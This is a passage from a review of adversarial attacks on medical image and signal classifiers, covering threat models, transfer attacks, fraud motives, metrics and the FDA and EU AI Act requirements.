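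One minute of EEG from the seizure detector's 19 electrodes contains 291,840 numbers, slightly more than Ma and Liang's longest ECG input. A colour-format X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, contains 150,528. For a linear classifier with equal weights, an attack is roughly 540 times as effective as random noise of the same amplitude on the EEG input and 390 times on the X-ray, compared with 14 times on one ECG heartbeat. The studies are consistent with a large gap between the effects of attacks and noise, but their tasks and networks differ too much to test how the gap grows with input size.

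Differences in scale are a greater obstacle to comparison. A budget of 0.005 means 0.5% of the standard deviation in *AERIAL* but 0.5% of the peak in Ma and Liang's CPSC2018 tests. An ECG lead is near zero most of the time, so its peak may be five or more times its standard deviation, and the same budget then allows a much larger change on the ECG. If the filtered EEG has a standard deviation of 10 microvolts, *AERIAL*'s budget is about 0.05 microvolts, far too small to see on an EEG trace.

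At the large attack budgets in *RobustSeiz*, a perturbation can be as big as the EEG itself, but the software still scores the detector against the original seizure markings. A neurologist might no longer find the seizure in such a recording. Mohammadi and Zarei did not have a neurologist check, so part of the measured drop in performance at those budgets could be correct behaviour.

Pal and colleagues asked a clinician about only the diffusion images. The diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images but only 73.8% of the images in the multi-disease task. In more than a quarter of the multi-disease images, the attack had apparently changed the visible disease as well as the network's answer. Han and colleagues' clinicians rarely saw such a change in ECGs, where the attack could change each sample only slightly. An image generator has no such limit on each pixel, so it can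 produce a smooth, natural-looking X-ray that shows a different disease.

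## What robustness curves say about clinical reliability

Ma and Liang's undefended network misclassified almost every CPSC2018 recording at a budget of 0.01, and a reader could easily conclude that such a network is unsafe for clinical use. That conclusion rests on four claims about the world outside the experiment:

1. Someone can alter the signal before the classifier reads it.
2. That person has the model or a close copy of it.
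3. The wrong diagnosis benefits them.
4. No clinician or second test catches the error.

White-box experiments assume that the attacker has access to the signal and the model, and they do not test the attacker's motive or the medical follow-up. Noise tests give little support to the argument that a network that fails under tiny adversarial changes must also be unreliable in ordinary use. On single heartbeats, a network's rank under PGD poorly predicted its rank under white noise. A move to another hospital has no equivalent of the perturbation budget.

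### Access to the signal

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, argue that medicine is unusually vulnerable to adversarial attacks because the people who submit data to an algorithm may have a stake in its output. A clinic that records and stores an ECG before sending it to an insurer controls the file until then, so it could alter the file without breaking into any system.

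The preprint also describes weaknesses in American record systems. Five vendors supply about half the market and hundreds supply the rest, and they share no method for verifying that data arrived unchanged. Hospitals also adopt fixes slowly. As late as 2013, most still coded diagnoses with a scheme published in 1978.

An outsider would have to get into the hospital network, the phone app or the device to alter a stored file. Laboratory studies suggest that interference can also change what some sensors measure, without access to the file.

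A manufacturer can block much of this access without changing the network. The recorder could compute and store a hash when it captures the signal. A hash is a short fingerprint of the data that changes if anyone alters a single sample. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, suggest adding this step to the rules that American clinical laboratories already follow. It would be one way to provide the guarantee against tampering that Han and colleagues proposed. It would also expose tampering by the clinic, as long as the clinic cannot replace the stored hash.

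### Access to the model

Finlayson and colleagues' 2018 experiments show how well an attack works when the attacker has only a close copy of the target network. They trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. They then computed attacks using 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.02, either on the network under test or on a second, independently trained network with the same architecture. The table gives accuracy, with the network's average confidence in brackets.

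| Input | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.0% (90.4%) | 94.9% (96.1%) | 87.6% (94.1%) |
| PGD, made on the tested network | 0.0% (100%) | 0.0% (100%) | 0.0% (100%) |
| PGD, made on the second network | 0.01% (90.9%) | 15.1% (92.6%) | 37.9% (92.0%) |

Even with the second network, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from random guessing. But an outsider attacking a commercial ECG network would have to guess its architecture and find comparable training data. The ECG and EEG results suggest that these obstacles matter a great deal. SCAR's pattern worked much less often on other architectures, while perturbations made on a full-precision EEG network worked almost perfectly on its 8-bit copy.

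Finlayson and colleagues expect medical imaging models to be easy to copy, because most successful systems start from one of a few pretrained networks and developers publish their designs to satisfy reviewers. ECG foundation models with public weights could make ECG classifiers similarly easy to copy. If a model's weights stay secret, a white-box curve shows the worst case, and accuracy would probably be higher under an attack by someone without access to the weights.

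### Who gains from a wrong diagnosis

The main reason to take the threat seriously is financial. American insurers pay according to codes for diagnoses and procedures, and some providers "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe medical fraud as a $250 billion industry. They also cite a less clear-cut case, in which the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome instead of the syndrome itself, because insurers were likely to refuse a claim for the syndrome. Every code in such a claim is accurate, but the doctor has chosen the combination to get past the insurer's checks.

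They expect the methods of fraud to escalate. If an insurer requires a network to confirm melanoma before paying for surgery, a dishonest clinic might first submit a photograph of another patient's mole. Once the insurer checks that the image belongs to the right patient, the clinic has a reason to perturb that patient's real image instead. Choosing borderline cases would make the fraud even harder to prove, because experts already disagree about them.

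Other parties could also benefit. A company running a drug trial could alter the wearable recordings that patients make after treatment. An insurer could perturb mildly positive images to avoid paying for surgery. A doctor might even alter inputs for a patient's sake, to keep an algorithm that wrongly predicts abuse from blocking a painkiller prescription.

In an ECG version of the billing case, an insurer might require a network to confirm AF before paying for an ablation, a procedure that scars small areas of the heart to stop the arrhythmia. The clinic would then want the network to classify normal ECGs as AF. Han and colleagues' targeted attack made the network classify AF as normal, so its success rate doesn't measure this risk. *ECGadv* tested attacks from normal to AF, which almost always succeeded, but it set no fixed limit on the perturbation.

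### Simpler ways to cheat

Sceptics reply that anyone who can alter a medical record has easier ways to commit fraud or harm a patient, such as billing for a procedure that was never performed or changing the written diagnosis or drug dose. Finlayson partly agreed in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), saying of malicious doctors, "There's way more effective ways to kill a person". He saw the risk in billing and similar disputes, where the two sides want different answers from the same algorithm.

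The $250 billion figure shows that many people have a motive, but they made that money without gradient attacks. Adversarial perturbations become worthwhile only when insurers check the raw signal with a network and also block simpler tricks such as swapping recordings. Finlayson and colleagues' examples describe checks that insurers might come to require, not ones that already exist for ECGs.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) sets a reasonable standard for this dispute. Researchers who claim to study security should give at least one realistic scenario that fits the rules of their attack. In most ECG studies, the attacker has a small L-infinity budget and full knowledge of the model's weights. The billing scenario explains why the change should be small, since an auditor may look at the trace, but not how the clinic would get the weights of the insurer's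 model. An employee of the manufacturer may have the weights but usually has no stake in a particular patient's diagnosis. A trial sponsor that knows which algorithm will be used to evaluate its results comes closer to having the data, the model and the motive.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. It finds that some would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. In others, academics attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. The paper also argues that ordinary security measures could have prevented or limited many of the attacks. Hashing an ECG at capture is one such measure.

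### The search for real cases

A non-exhaustive search found no documented gradient attacks on deployed ECG systems. This agrees with a 2019 *Science* article in which Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that such attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context".

Reports from network security are similar. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) quotes Apruzzese and colleagues' conclusion that "Real attackers don't compute gradients." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their finding that no concrete evidence links a real intrusion to a gradient attack. The comparison with medicine is imperfect. These attacks are impractical on network traffic partly because its features constrain each other, whereas someone with an ECG file can change every sample independently.

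The absence of known cases is good evidence against frequent, disruptive attacks, because hospitals would notice them. It is weaker evidence against quiet fraud, because a successful perturbation leaves a normal-looking trace and a plausible diagnosis. Without a hash made when the signal was recorded, an investigator may have nothing to compare the file with.

The known attacks on hospitals are much cruder than gradient attacks. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) cites the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospital systems and medical devices worldwide, and a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. Criminals who can make money by shutting down a hospital have little reason to alter its ECGs.

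Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues recognised that rules written before any real attack might assume the wrong attacker and be hard to change later. They also opposed keeping vulnerable algorithms out of use until they are resilient, since patients would lose the benefits in the meantime. They preferred small steps such as hashing, which seems right given how little anyone knows about real attackers.

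### Whether anyone catches the error

A second test catches false positives much more readily than false negatives. The review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* describes the near-term role of these networks as choosing patients for confirmatory tests. In EAGLE, a randomised trial in primary care, doctors received a network's prediction of whether a patient's heart was pumping weakly. They ordered more ultrasound scans for patients with a positive result and found more cases within 90 days. If an attack had created a false positive, the scan would probably have exposed it, though the patient would have had an unnecessary test.

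A false negative usually leads to no follow-up test. A patient whose weak heart goes undetected gets no scan unless symptoms or another finding prompt one, so an attack that hides disease also prevents the test that would have revealed it. In fraud, by contrast, the clinic wants the false positive and may perform the follow-up procedure itself.

A clinician who reads the trace should catch many rhythm errors, since the readers in Han and colleagues' study nearly always saw the same rhythm before and after the attack. Unsupervised consumer devices lack that safeguard, and it can't work for conditions that clinicians cannot see on an ECG. Repeated recordings help in both settings. For example, someone trying to hide AF from a watch that records daily has to alter every recording that shows it.

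Han and colleagues also mention pacemakers and defibrillators, which act on the heart's signal within seconds, so there is no time for a second test. These devices would be the most dangerous target, but none of the ECG experiments described earlier attacked their software.

### From harm per attack to the rate of harm

A robustness curve gives the error rate among attacked signals. To estimate how many patients would be harmed, a hospital also needs to know how many signals attackers would target and which ones.

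Suppose a clinic records 10,000 ECGs, of which 200 show AF, and its classifier, with a sensitivity of 90%, finds 180 of them. An attacker alters 1% of the recordings at random, and the classifier misses every attacked case of AF. On average the attacker hits two AF recordings, of which the classifier would have found 1.8, so it now finds 178.2. In general,

sensitivity in use = (1 − q) × clean sensitivity + q × sensitivity under attack,

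where q is the share of AF recordings that the attacker alters. Here q is 0.01 and the result is 89.1%. The clinic would not notice, because chance alone typically moves the number of detected cases by about four.

An attacker who picks the patients can do far more damage with the same 100 alterations.

| Attack | AF recordings altered | AF found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 180 | 90% |
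| 100 recordings at random | 2 on average | 178.2 | 89.1% |
| 100 AF recordings at random | 100 | 90 | 45% |
| 100 AF recordings that the classifier would have found | 100 | 80 | 40% |

The robustness curve is the same in all four rows. An attacker who targeted one patient would lower the count from 180 to 179. No audit would detect that change, but the missed diagnosis could be serious for the patient.

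The same formula helps to decide whether a defence is worth its cost. Finlayson and colleagues' preprint raises this as an ethical problem, because a defence that lowers clean accuracy harms ordinary patients in order to protect the victims of attacks. If a defence loses a points on clean signals and gains b points on attacked ones, it reduces the total number of errors only when the attacked share exceeds

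a / (a + b).

On CPSC2018, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Wiedeman and Wang's ensemble by 21.9 points and raised its accuracy under attack by 7.4 points at a budget of 0.025. It would reduce total errors only if attackers altered more than about three-quarters of all recordings. Ma and Liang's NSR network lost 0.5 points on clean MIT-BIH beats and gained 84 under PGD at 0.05, so it would reduce total errors once attackers altered more than about 0.6% of beats. Both calculations treat all errors as equally harmful and assume the measured accuracy under attack is correct.

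### Errors that an average hides

An attack can make a classifier useless for its purpose while barely changing its accuracy. Suppose the classifier in the example also has a specificity of 95%, so it correctly clears 95% of the 9,800 recordings without AF. It then gets 9,490 of the 10,000 recordings right, or 94.9%. An attack that hides every case of AF and leaves the other recordings alone lowers accuracy only to 93.1%, but sensitivity falls from 90% to zero. A classifier that never reported AF would be 98% accurate, because only 200 of the recordings have AF.

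AUROC has a different limitation. It can stay high under an attack that makes a device miss disease, because it depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the device compares each score with a fixed threshold. If an attack lowers the AF score of every recording by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change, but the device could miss every case. AUROC does fall when an attack lowers the scores of cases with the disease and raises the scores of those without it, as in Finlayson and colleagues' tests, where it fell to zero.

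When a dataset covers many diagnoses, scores are often averaged across them as well. In *Position*, Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026) surveyed 28 papers on pretrained ECG models. The headline score in 25 of them was macro-AUROC, the unweighted average of the AUROCs for all the diagnoses. Ten papers gave no results for individual diagnoses, and twelve gave no confidence intervals for their main results. These papers studied unaltered ECGs, but a robustness curve drawn with macro-AUROC would also hide differences between diagnoses at every perturbation budget.

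Rare diagnoses are the hardest to assess. In the standard PTB-XL test set, 13 diagnoses have fewer than ten examples each. For a diagnosis with nine examples, the 95% confidence interval for a network's sensitivity is 66% to 100% if it detects all nine, and 0% to 34% if an attack makes it miss them all. Nine examples are therefore enough to show a fall from detecting every case to detecting none, but too few to show whether a defence that detects seven is better than one that detects six.

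Berger and colleagues recommend leaving such diagnoses out of numerical comparisons. That makes sense for ranking models, but it could hide the worst effects of an attack, since Tiwari found that attacks disproportionately harmed rare heartbeat classes. A robustness study could leave these diagnoses out of its summary score and still report the raw counts, for example "9 of 9 found before the attack, 2 of 9 after".

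### What a study should report at each budget

For a device with a stated purpose, Berger and colleagues ask for sensitivity, specificity and predictive values at the threshold the device will use. The predictive values are the shares of positive and negative results that are correct. In the AF example, the classifier raises 180 correct alarms and 490 false ones, so only 27% of its positive results are correct even without an attack.

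A robustness study should give sensitivity and specificity for each diagnosis at every perturbation budget, with the number of cases and a confidence interval. The threshold must stay where the developer set it on clean validation data, because a clinic cannot adjust it for attacks it doesn't know about. The study should include attacks that hide atrial fibrillation, to test sensitivity, and attacks that cause false detections of it, to test specificity. Sensitivity matters most for missed treatment, while specificity matters for billing fraud and unnecessary treatment.

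The same table should also report the classifier's confidence, because a rule that sends only uncertain cases to a doctor would miss confident errors like those in Finlayson and colleagues' white-box tests. The most useful figure is the share of wrong answers for each diagnosis with confidence too high to trigger referral.

A study comparing two defences should test both on the same recordings and give a confidence interval for the difference between the defences. It should also show the results at each budget, to guard against ranking reversals like the one in the CPSC2018 summary scores.

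### What American regulators ask for

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in effect since 29 March 2023, covers "cyber devices", meaning devices with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Their makers must submit plans for handling vulnerabilities after sale, show that their processes give reasonable assurance of security, and list each device's software components.

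The FDA's current guidance on these duties dates from 3 February 2026. It covers a wider range of devices, including those with AI, but its recommendations are not binding. Its security objectives include authenticity, which covers data integrity, and the ability to install security updates promptly. The level of protection the FDA expects depends partly on how easily someone could exploit a weakness and how much harm a patient could suffer. An unconnected thermometer needs little protection, much less than one that controls a treatment.

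According to Censinet, a healthcare security vendor, manufacturers have to assess exploitability instead of the probability of an attack. This suits adversarial examples, because nobody has the data to estimate that probability. A robustness curve can help by showing how small a change is enough to cause a misclassification, but the manufacturer still has to explain who could make that change. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that the guidance expects risk assessment and threat modelling but does not mandate specific technical measures. The manufacturer would therefore choose the attack and the perturbation budget.

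The FDA's draft guidance on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published on 7 January 2025, is more explicit about the threat. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on FDA draft Guidance on Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* lists model evasion, data poisoning and data leakage among the threats in the draft. In security, evasion means changing an input so that a model gets it wrong, which includes every attack in the ECG studies. Blue Goat Cyber, a vendor of security services for medical devices, still described the document as a draft in August 2026.

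FDA reviewers already seem to be asking about these risks. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in security questions about AI devices, even those whose only connection is a USB port. The law firm's examples are data management, data poisoning and access to personal data, so its account does not show how often the FDA asks about evasion attacks.

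### What the EU AI Act will require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Their instructions must state their accuracy and how the provider measured it. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, the article's term for inputs designed to make a model err. An AI medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, which applies to most diagnostic software in the EU.

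These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices.

Article 15 sets no perturbation budget, attack method or minimum accuracy. It calls on the European Commission to encourage the development of robustness benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually settle some of these choices. It also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". That term clearly covers a criminal who breaks into a hospital network, but it may not cover a clinic that alters its own patients' ECGs before sending them to an insurer. Device law might not cover the clinic's case either, because software that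 an insurer uses only to check claims is not obviously a medical device.
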